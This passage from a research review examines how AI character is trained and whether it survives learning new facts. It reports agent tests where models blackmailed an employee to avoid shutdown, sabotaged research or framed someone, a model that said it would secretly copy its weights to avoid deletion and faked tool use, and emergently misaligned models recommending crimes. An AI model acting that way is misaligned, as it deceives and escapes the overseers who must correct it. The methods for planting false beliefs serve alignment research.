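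Anthropic had run into that problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes tests in which a model works as an agent in a fictional company and has a chance to pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, the model reads that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models tried to blackmail him. Others sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

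The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's training in good behaviour was chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agent setting, the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model could play the right character but didn't always do so.

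The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. To get such answers, the researchers added instructions about values such as honesty and openness while generating the data, then removed those instructions before training. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice.

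| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice also did better than those trained on temptation scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations very unlike those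 in its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the improvement would survive training with other aims. A model that keeps learning might need its character training repeated between updates.

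Trained character may not transfer reliably, even in models that pass these tests. The tests cover a limited set of fictional situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. In mid-2026 Anthropic published case studies of advanced models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this assessment, since its best methods took many attempts to find and the most obvious approach had largely failed.

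### What is taught and what is selected

Calling character "learned behaviour" can mean that a model has learned how a certain character acts, or that it has learned when to be that character. If a model can play several characters, its overall behaviour depends on both:

p(behaviour | situation) = Σ p(character | situation) × p(behaviour | character, situation)

The sum runs over all the characters the model might play. For example, a careful character might ask before deleting a file 98% of the time, and a careless one 60% of the time. A model that plays the careful character in 95% of chats and the careless one in the rest would ask about 96% of the time. If it played the careful character in only half of its agent work, it would ask 79% of the time there, even though neither character had changed.

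The effects of Claude's name and of the stories fit this pattern. The stories presumably made the model expect better behaviour from AIs in general. Other parts of a character have to be taught. Kutasov and colleagues treated the content of Claude's constitution as new knowledge, and found that the model learned it better from documents than from chat. Marks and colleagues point out that fiction has few examples of some traits an AI may need, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of itself.

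Teaching a model about a character doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it. Even after training on the constitution, models including Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

No experiment has yet measured how much of a model's character is taught and how much is selected. The models in *Open Character Training* had already been through post-training, so the results can't isolate what came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues say they lack a good way to judge how much post-training adds, and they expect it to add more as companies do more of it. For now, selection seems to explain more about the individual traits, and teaching more about how they combine. Llama, Qwen and Gemma could all act gently or arrogantly on request before their character training. Training on the loving constitution taught them which of these traits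 to favor when the prompt didn't specify one.

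## Whether character occupies a separate part of the model

In *Open Character Training*, models took on a loving character with little change in most of their scores on tests of ability. It is tempting to conclude that character forms a layer of its own, which developers could leave alone while a model learns new facts. That idea can mean any of four things:

- In a model's behaviour, character and factual knowledge can vary independently.
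- Character and facts have distinct activations.
- Character and facts depend on distinct weights.
- Developers can train either one without changing the other.

A model that keeps learning needs the last of these four claims to be true. Most of the evidence concerns the first three, and each of those could be true even if the next claim on the list is false.

### Why the four claims can come apart

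Fact and tone can vary independently in a network's behaviour even when warmth has no direction of its own in activation space. For example, a network with two units could name a capital, either Lima or Quito, in a warm or a cold tone. The first unit is on for Lima and off for Quito. The second is on for a cold "Lima" or a warm "Quito", and off otherwise. The network can give all four answers, but making an answer warmer means switching the second unit off for Lima and on for Quito, which are changes in opposite directions.

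Distinct activations can also come from shared weights. Suppose in a different two-unit network, the direction [1, 1] tracks warmth and the direction [1, −1] tracks whether a statement is true. Because the directions are at right angles, a researcher can change the activations along one without changing them along the other. But each unit contributes to both directions, so if a weight change during training raises the first unit's activation by 0.2, the readings for warmth and truth both rise by 0.2.

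Even if a model stored character and knowledge in separate weights, training it on new facts could still change its character. Suppose a company trains a model on a pump repair manual written in curt prose. Learning how the pump works and learning to write curtly both help the model predict the manual, so ordinary training adjusts the weights for both. The company could freeze the weights for manner, but they would then receive different activations from the parts of the network that had changed, and could produce a different manner.

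The best-supported claim is that character and knowledge are independent in behaviour, though this independence has limits. The misaligned persona in *Open Character Training* lowered Llama's score on a test of academic knowledge by 13.5 points, and the habit of admitting ignorance depends on what a model knows. Researchers have to look inside the network to test the other claims.

### A map of characters in activation space

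Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They used 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. They combined five different instructions for playing each role with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed answers in which the tested model had not taken on the role, and separated full role-play from answers in which it still called itself an AI.

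The researchers recorded the activations at a middle layer and averaged them over all the tokens in a role's answers. The average is a role vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A role could have one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

Principal component analysis then found the main ways the role vectors differ. It picks out the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Four of these directions accounted for 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

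The largest component was nearly the same in all three models, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default assistant lay almost at the reviewers' end of this component, but nearer the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an axis that measures how close a model is to its usual character:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

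The role components also accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 assistant answers from ordinary chats, which is a large share for a few directions out of thousands. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

These figures do not show that the map of characters contains no facts. A role affects what a model writes about as well as how it writes, so a model playing a chef will write about food. Gemma's second component has chefs and bartenders at one end and theorists and summarizers at the other, which could reflect topic as much as personality. Moving a model along the Assistant Axis can also change what it states as fact. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it said that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it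 claimed to have been born in São Paulo. However, keeping activations within a normal range along the axis hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether post-training had created the map. They ran the answers written by post-trained Gemma through the base model, which has had no post-training, and repeated the analysis. They compared the two models' results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the three largest components, and above 0.99 for individual role vectors.

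Some of this similarity was to be expected because both models were processing the same text. The result shows that a model can already tell characters apart after pretraining, but not that it would play them in the same way. A further test gives some evidence about what the base models write. Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of base Gemma and base Llama towards the assistant end while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones. As the selection view would predict, post-training seems mostly to place the assistant among characters the model already represents after pretraining, rather than to add a separate part for character.

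A comparison of truth and refusal gives more direct evidence for distinct activations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a truth direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. They found a refusal direction in a similar way, using harmful and harmless requests. The truth direction was much the same before and after post-training, and it still worked when the researchers moved it from one model to the other. The refusal direction changed, and the one from the base model had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. Post-training can therefore alter the activations behind a habit while largely sparing those that track truth, although refusal is only one habit.

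Lu and colleagues expect that the weights hold some aspects of the assistant's character that never appear explicitly in the activations. They also doubt that a single linear direction can capture the whole persona.

### Where researchers have located facts

Language models of this type alternate between two sorts of block. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks process the activations for each token separately. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks act as memories. In simplified form, a block computes

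output = Σ f(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Each set of weights kᵢ responds to a pattern in the activations h, such as a mention of Peru's capital. The matching set vᵢ then makes certain words, such as "Lima", more likely in the output. In 2022 Dai and colleagues identified individual "knowledge neurons" in these blocks, and Meng and colleagues showed how to trace a fact to particular places in the network and edit it there.

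Du and colleagues used a version of this tracing. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then ran it on a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one, and measured how far the model's verdict moved:

effect = log [p("TRUE") / p("FALSE")]

If the replacement turns the verdict from false to true, that place carries information about the fact. The important places were at the city, the country and the last token.

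Tracing has proved a poor guide to where to edit a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits succeed more often where tracing finds a fact. Once the analysis accounted for the choice of layer to edit, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in success. Tracing shows where information passes on the way to an answer, but many other weights can influence that answer, so an edit elsewhere may work just as well.

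Researchers still use the broader idea that feed-forward blocks are important for factual recall. In 2025, Du and colleagues used tracing to compare models rather than to choose where to edit. They found that post-training left the overall pattern of important places in Llama 3.1 8B intact. The correlation between the maps for the base and post-trained versions was between 0.98 and 0.998, depending on the set of facts. The maps were coarse, because the researchers set the lower half of the range of effects to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. At single places, the two versions differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

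### Personality masks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for character in the weights by removing many of them. They had a model process sample text typical of one personality and recorded the average size of each activation. Every weight then received a score:

score = |weight| × average |activation entering that weight|

The researchers scored each weight by multiplying it by its average input, so a weight of 0.5 with an average input of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 with an average input of 2 scores 0.2. For each output of a layer, they kept the highest-scoring weights and set the others to zero. The resulting mask, a list of which weights to keep, requires no training, and software can apply a different mask for each character.

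Ye and colleagues' main test used the Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of traits. They acknowledge that the scheme is not a validated psychological test. With the simple score, 69% of attempts to switch Llama 2 13B to a chosen type succeeded when the researchers removed 40% of the weights, but only 44% succeeded when they removed 60%. With a refined version of the score, 75% succeeded.

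The masks for opposed traits were almost identical. Those for introversion and extraversion differed in 1.34% of their entries, and the average over the four pairs was about 1%. The masks differed slightly more in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks (1.44% against 1.28% for introversion and extraversion). Feed-forward blocks also contain most of the weights in these models, so most of the differences are in the blocks that researchers have linked to factual recall.

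This overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two functions can share a very large block without sharing individual weights. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Du and colleagues compared the weights for personality with those for particular facts. The scoring method also makes similar masks more likely. The size of a weight is the same for every character, so two masks can differ only where the average activations differ enough to change the ranking. The 1% also doesn't contain a whole personality, since the model still needs the other weights to write anything.

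To test whether the masked weights cause the change, Ye and colleagues undid the mask one weight matrix at a time. Without a mask, Llama 3 8B tested as ENFJ, an extraverted and "judging" type. With a mask for INFP, an introverted and "perceiving" type, it gave 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones. Restoring an early feed-forward matrix changed this to 6 perceiving and 13 judging, while restoring an attention matrix did not bring the judging answers back. But restoring the feed-forward matrix also raised the number of "thinking" answers from 3 to 9, although ENFJ and INFP are both "feeling" types, so the model had not simply returned to its original character. These results also come from a personality questionnaire, which can be a poor guide to behavior.

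The researchers developed a second method that gives opposed characters separate weights. For example, they excluded the weights chosen for a power-seeking mask from the mask for the opposite character. This improved most results, but because the method imposed the separation, it is not evidence that the model was already divided that way. Fine-tuning worked better still. On a test of power-seeking, Llama 2 scored 41% with written instructions, up to 56.5% with masks and 64% after fine-tuning.

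The masks appeared to remove little of the model's knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 37.8% on MMLU without a mask and 36.2% to 36.9% with one. All of these scores are low, though. Guessing would give 25%, and other researchers have measured more than 60% for the same model, so the test may have missed a larger loss.

### Adding post-training to a model that has learned something new

Subtracting one set of weights from another gives a more practical test of separation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took Llama 2 before and after post-training and calculated the change in every weight:

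chat vector = post-trained weights − base weights

They then trained the base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the chat vector to the resulting weights. If the addition works, the new model should be able to use Chinese and behave like an assistant, without any post-training in Chinese.

The vector largely transferred the character to the new model. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning in Chinese instead. On prompts about insults, 13.5% of the new model's answers were unsafe, against 66% for the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues also report that the vector did not damage knowledge, because a smaller model scored 25.9% on a Chinese knowledge test without it and 26.9% with it. But guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the smaller model had hardly any measurable knowledge to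 lose.

In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran a stronger test. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 on a document about a subject new to the models. They then added the weight changes that post-training had made to the original model, and asked the resulting models 60 questions about the document.

| Test (scores in %) | 8B, standard | 8B, new document plus difference | 70B, standard | 70B, new document plus difference |
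|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Using tools (BFCL) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

The models had learned the document and still followed instructions, although the smaller one became clearly worse at using tools and writing code. This is the best evidence that developers can train facts and assistant behaviour separately and then combine them. None of these tests measured honesty, warmth or patience, so they provide only indirect evidence about character.

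*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) applied the same arithmetic to character. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be high or low in each of the Big Five traits, then subtracted the original weights. Adding a multiple of one of these differences changed the matching trait smoothly. Agreeableness, for instance, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. They also added the differences to related models trained for role-play, Korean and images.

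The traits were harder to control together. When Sun and colleagues added five differences at once, the average correlation between the chosen strengths and the traits fell from above 0.9 to between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on how they merged the weights. They had to keep each difference small, because the models followed instructions less well when the strengths added up to more than 2. A GPT model scored the traits from interviews in which the models talked about themselves. When the researchers looked at the models' choice of words instead, the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.30.

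### Why addition can work without separate weights

Addition can succeed even when facts and behaviour share every weight. Let δ be the change in the weights from learning new text and τ the change from post-training. If some measure of the model's output, f, varies smoothly with the weights θ, then for small changes

f(θ + δ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + effect of δ alone + effect of τ alone + δᵀHτ

The matrix H describes how much the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. If the last term is small, the two effects add up, even if δ and τ change the same weights. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes that the change from post-training is typically small compared with the original weights, which helps keep that term small.

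Cao and colleagues tested this kind of additivity on benchmark scores. They predicted each combined model's score by adding the improvement post-training gave the old base model to the new base model's score. These predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the actual scores.

They also suggest that different kinds of information occupy separate subspaces of the weights, because they found a cosine similarity near zero between weight changes from post-training on different data. But a cosine similarity near zero means only that the changes are nearly at right angles, as two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions nearly always are. Directions at right angles can also involve the same weights, as [1, 1] and [1, −1] do. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) gives a different hint that the two kinds of learning leave different traces. It reports that further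 training on code or biomedical text can shift the weights without necessarily producing the pattern across layers that it links to post-training.

If the changes are large, the interaction between them can make the model much worse. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took five versions of OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each on mathematics. They then added the resulting weight changes from each version to the other versions. The last version solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. Adding the change from the version just before it raised this to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning the last version directly (75.5%). Adding the change from the earliest version lowered it to 19.6%.

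Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are close together in a linearly connected region, where models with weights in between the two also perform well. A weight difference that encodes a character could therefore become less effective as the underlying model keeps learning.

### The argument for a separate layer

The success of this arithmetic suggests that character is a separate part of the model and that learning facts should not change it. On this view, pretraining supplies facts and post-training supplies character, so subtracting the base weights from the post-trained weights leaves only the character. Developers can then add that difference to a model that has learned new facts.

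It is only roughly true that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training gives it its character. Pretraining also supplies many of the characters a model can play, and post-training affects how it represents facts. When Du and colleagues copied a base model's activations for a fact into the post-trained model, the activations nearly always worked. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training had created new representations of the same facts.

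Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version does not isolate character either, because the difference includes everything that post-training changed. One of Huang and colleagues' Chinese models replied in Chinese to only 20.9% of the safety prompts after they added the chat vector, evidently because Llama 2's post-training had also taught that model to answer in English. Adding only half the vector fixed the language, but unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Fine-tuning the model in Chinese before adding the vector avoided both problems. A weight difference can also consist largely of facts. Cao and colleagues subtracted base Llama 3 from a version with medical post-training and added the difference to base Llama 3.1. The result scored 89.4% on a test of clinical knowledge, compared with 75.1% for the standard post-trained Llama 3.

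Developers can add post-training to a model that has learned something new if its weights have not moved too far from the original's. But this doesn't show that character occupies a separate part of the model, since small changes to shared weights can add up in the same way.

These experiments also don't show that learning facts leaves character unchanged. The base model learned the new material before the researchers added the assistant's behaviour, so the new training could not have damaged that behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tried the usual order. They gave the post-trained Llama 2 the same Chinese text and fine-tuning as a base model to which they added the chat vector at the end. The model that started as an assistant received a lower rating (6.5 against 7.4) and gave more unsafe answers about crime (14.5% against 2.5%). In one conversation, it did not follow an instruction to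 remember the words "lightning bolt", while the other model did.

Companies could update a model more safely by first teaching the base model new facts and then adding the assistant's behaviour back. But a model that learns directly from use already has its character when the new training begins, and some new facts can change its behaviour even when the training text contains no examples of the new behaviour.

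## When learning facts or narrow tasks changes character

Several experiments have changed a model's behaviour by training it on statements of fact or on examples of a narrow task, such as writing code. The data contained no guidance on how an assistant should act. These results are the most serious objection to the idea that developers can add to a model's knowledge without changing its character, because a model that keeps learning will be trained on many facts and narrow tasks.

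### A new fact about AI

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a false belief into Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and then looked for changes in its behaviour. The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with a short description of a world in which some claim is true. Another model expands the description into thousands of varied documents written as if the claim were true. The target model then trains on those documents as it would in pretraining.

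The claim was that in 2027 the Machine Cognition Consortium, a research body that does not exist, had assessed 14 advanced AI systems and found 11 of them to be moral persons, whose interests people must take into account. The model went through 6,903 training documents three times, for about 23 million tokens in all. The documents ranged from industry articles to patent claims. The tests of belief came from *Believe It or Not* (2025). In one, a second model spends four turns arguing that the claim is false. The trained model scored highly on these tests, and so did the original model when the researcher put the description in its prompt.

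The next test used 50 questions about an AI caught taking bitcoin from its user's wallet. The AI defended itself by saying it had done degrading work without pay. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The trained model did in 38% of its answers, and the original model did much more often when its prompt included the description.

The researcher also ran seven longer scenarios, in which one model questioned or tempted the tested model for up to 30 turns and another scored the result. The trained model completed each scenario five times, but the original model often completed only four because some runs failed. Only an interview about the welfare of AI systems produced a large change. The trained model called itself a moral person, although the fictional finding was about 11 other systems. In one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion,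 though it said disabling a shutdown mechanism would be wrong. Its score was bad partly because it kept citing the Consortium, and the questioner kept pointing out that the Consortium did not exist.

In a scenario about leaked evidence of AI mistreatment, the trained model began to fake its use of software tools, so its poor score there had little to do with its new belief. Scores barely changed in the other five scenarios, where the model could resist a shutdown, blackmail an executive, save another AI from deletion, pay an AI without permission, or favour an AI over a human when resources were short.

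The belief seemed to need a cue. When a user announced a plan to delete an annoying model, the trained model raised no concerns. When the user added that the annoying model was a "long-horizon" agent, a phrase from the training documents, the trained model's response considered whether deletion might be like ending a person's life. Most of the bitcoin questions lacked such cues, while the prompt was always in context, which may be why the prompt had a larger effect than training.

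This kind of change in behaviour need not be a change in character, as with the shop's assistant that learned of a recall. A model that already gives weight to the interests of persons will give more weight to those of AIs once it learns that some AIs are persons. The prompting result supports this reading, since the original model's dispositions and the claim were enough to produce the sympathy. The comparison is imperfect because a prompted model may just be going along with what it has read. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models give up beliefs supplied in a prompt more easily under push-back than beliefs from synthetic documents.

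The secret copying is harder to explain as an old value applied to a new fact, since a person with interests of their own can still refuse to deceive an employer. But the model only talked about it in an interview, and did not do it in scenarios where it could have. Nobody gave the original model the same interview with the claim in its prompt, which would have helped to show whether training had added anything.

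### How far a single fact spreads

Most facts have nothing to do with AI or morality, and their side effects are easier to measure. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained several models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords. One of them ended by linking the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, as

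priming = average of [p(keyword) after training ÷ p(keyword) before training]

where the average runs over unrelated prompts on the same theme, here colours. The best predictor was how surprising the keyword had been in its text. If the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, the keyword spread, and above that level it hardly did. The effect was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

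False facts can also have a more general effect. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment that trained Llama 3 8B on blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter. Before training, a probe for truth separated simple truths from simple falsehoods by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the falsehood used in training. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left it at 0.88 or 0.89. Training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so an abrupt change of subject may have a similar effect without any falsehoods.

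Both experiments suggest that adding a plausible fact to a model that already knows the subject has small, local side effects, though neither measured character. Facts about who is speaking can have much larger effects.

### Facts about the speaker

Weird generalisation is a broad change in behaviour that follows from narrow and apparently harmless data. Berczi, Kim and colleagues studied it in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using true biographical details about Adolf Hitler. No single detail was objectionable or enough to identify him. Each was written as a question and a first-person answer. For example, the answer to a question about the speaker's birthplace was that he was born in Austria, near the German border.

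The researchers placed these exchanges in the context window of Llama 3.3 70B without training the model on them. With about six exchanges, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with ten or so it usually did. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of them about everyday life or science, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

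Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden switch with the same Bayesian reasoning as the persona selection model. If every fact multiplies the odds of a character by the same factor r, then

odds after n facts = starting odds × rⁿ

Suppose the odds of a particular character start at one in a million and each fact multiplies them by ten. After three facts the odds are still only one in a thousand. After six they are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favor. The facts together identify one person, though no single fact does, and the model then fills in the rest of his character from what it learned in pretraining.

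Fine-tuning can produce the same switch and make it hard to undo. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts, then put ordinary assistant answers in its context window to try to reverse the switch. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five.

Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced almost no change of persona in context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest this is because such facts do not point to a well-known character. The form of the data probably matters too. A model would learn about Hitler from a biography of him, but these exchanges gave the model evidence about itself, because the answers appeared where the assistant's own answers normally do.

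### Further pretraining and the Big Five

The style of ordinary documents might also change a model's manner. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, including legal opinions, classic literature, medical research and programming forums. They then gave each version a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and concluded that the texts had given the models distinct and stable personalities.

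The scores only weakly support that. On the five-point scale, the largest drop was in extraversion, from 3.33 to 2.91, for two versions trained on technical forums and code. Neuroticism fell from 3.14 to 2.75 after training on literature, while agreeableness never changed by more than about 0.2. Individual answers varied much more, with standard deviations between about 1.1 and 1.6. Random answers from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's scores were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44, so its answers looked almost random.

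The starting model had no post-training and so no settled assistant character, which left little personality to change. The study also relied on the model's self-descriptions, which predict behaviour poorly. It does not show how the same texts would affect the behaviour of a post-trained assistant.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on narrow tasks has changed models' character more than training on facts has. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

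In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and also got it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously absurd advice. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

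To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, a lot of which people can interpret. They compared the activations before and after fine-tuning, selected the directions that had grown most, and steered the model along each. One of these directions was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

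Their explanation resembles the one for the biographical facts. A malicious or careless speaker is more likely than a helpful one to give someone flawed code without a warning, so strengthening that character helps the model predict the training data. The model then takes on that character's other habits too. Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. A reward carries far less detail than a written example, which suggests that the training drew on a character the model already had.

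The same kind of inference can also reverse the broad change. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment, and training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

### A different persona, or a damaged cast

In the explanation so far, training moves the assistant towards another character without damaging the model's ability to portray characters. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that training also makes the model worse at telling characters apart and at playing each one consistently.

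They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered a questionnaire about morality ten times as each one. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as

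robustness = 1 ÷ average standard deviation of repeated answers

and it fell by an average of 75%.

Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly. The original models rated both as unimportant when asked to play toxic characters, so these changes do not look like those of a model that has simply turned wicked. In one Qwen model, the activations for different characters also varied along somewhat fewer directions, but the difference was clear only in the last few layers, and the researchers trained only one model per condition.

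Fine-tuning on secure code reduced robustness by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%, although it left that model's alignment score as high as before. Most of the loss of consistency therefore came from narrow fine-tuning in general, and harmful content increased the loss. This may be the more important result for a model that keeps learning, since most of its training will be on harmless tasks.

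*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a third explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training. This cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Evidence about what the models treat as true also suggests that something deeper than role-play is involved. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They trained some models on 300 answers in the character's voice and others with the fuller procedure of *Open Character Training*. They then tested the models on false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". For comparison, they tested an emergently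 misaligned model on other kinds of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" in the activations | Stands by the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Full character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

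In the first column of results, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. For the misaligned model, this column covers only the claims about atrocities. A model can evidently speak as Darwin and still treat his errors as false. Emergent misalignment changed both how the model spoke and which claims it treated as true. The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different sets of claims, and a probe may partly respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text. But the behavioural results agree with the probe results.

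The two main interpretations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Steering the models along a single direction shows that a shift towards a malicious character can cause much of the bad behaviour, but this does not explain why the models also became erratic when playing tour guides.

### Why some behaviour spreads and some stays put

Not all narrow training transforms a model. If it did, companies could hardly fine-tune models at all. Whether a change spreads beyond the training task depends on what the data imply about the assistant, how much of the data is bad, and the context in which the model learned.

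Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the content of the data separately from its form. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the directions behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. They matched the best of these pages with suitable questions and trained models to give the human-written text as the answer. At most 4.6% of the trained models' answers were coherent and misaligned, and in that case nearly a third of all answers were incoherent. When the models were instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than a tenth of answers incoherent. Training on pairs inspired by random web pages gave 4.0% under the same settings.

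The villainous content mattered mainly when it read like something an assistant would write. Vetter and colleagues can't yet say whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. One interpretation they offer is that such data tie an existing character to the assistant's role. Documents can do this too if they are about AI. The reports on moral personhood led Qwen to make claims about itself, and Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs made Claude models less likely to resort to blackmail.

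The share of bad data also matters. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Activation of the toxic-persona direction began to rise when only 5% of the data was bad, before behavioural tests detected any misalignment.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the context of learning. They trained 120 models to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or flattering users, each under a particular system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They then measured how closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt:

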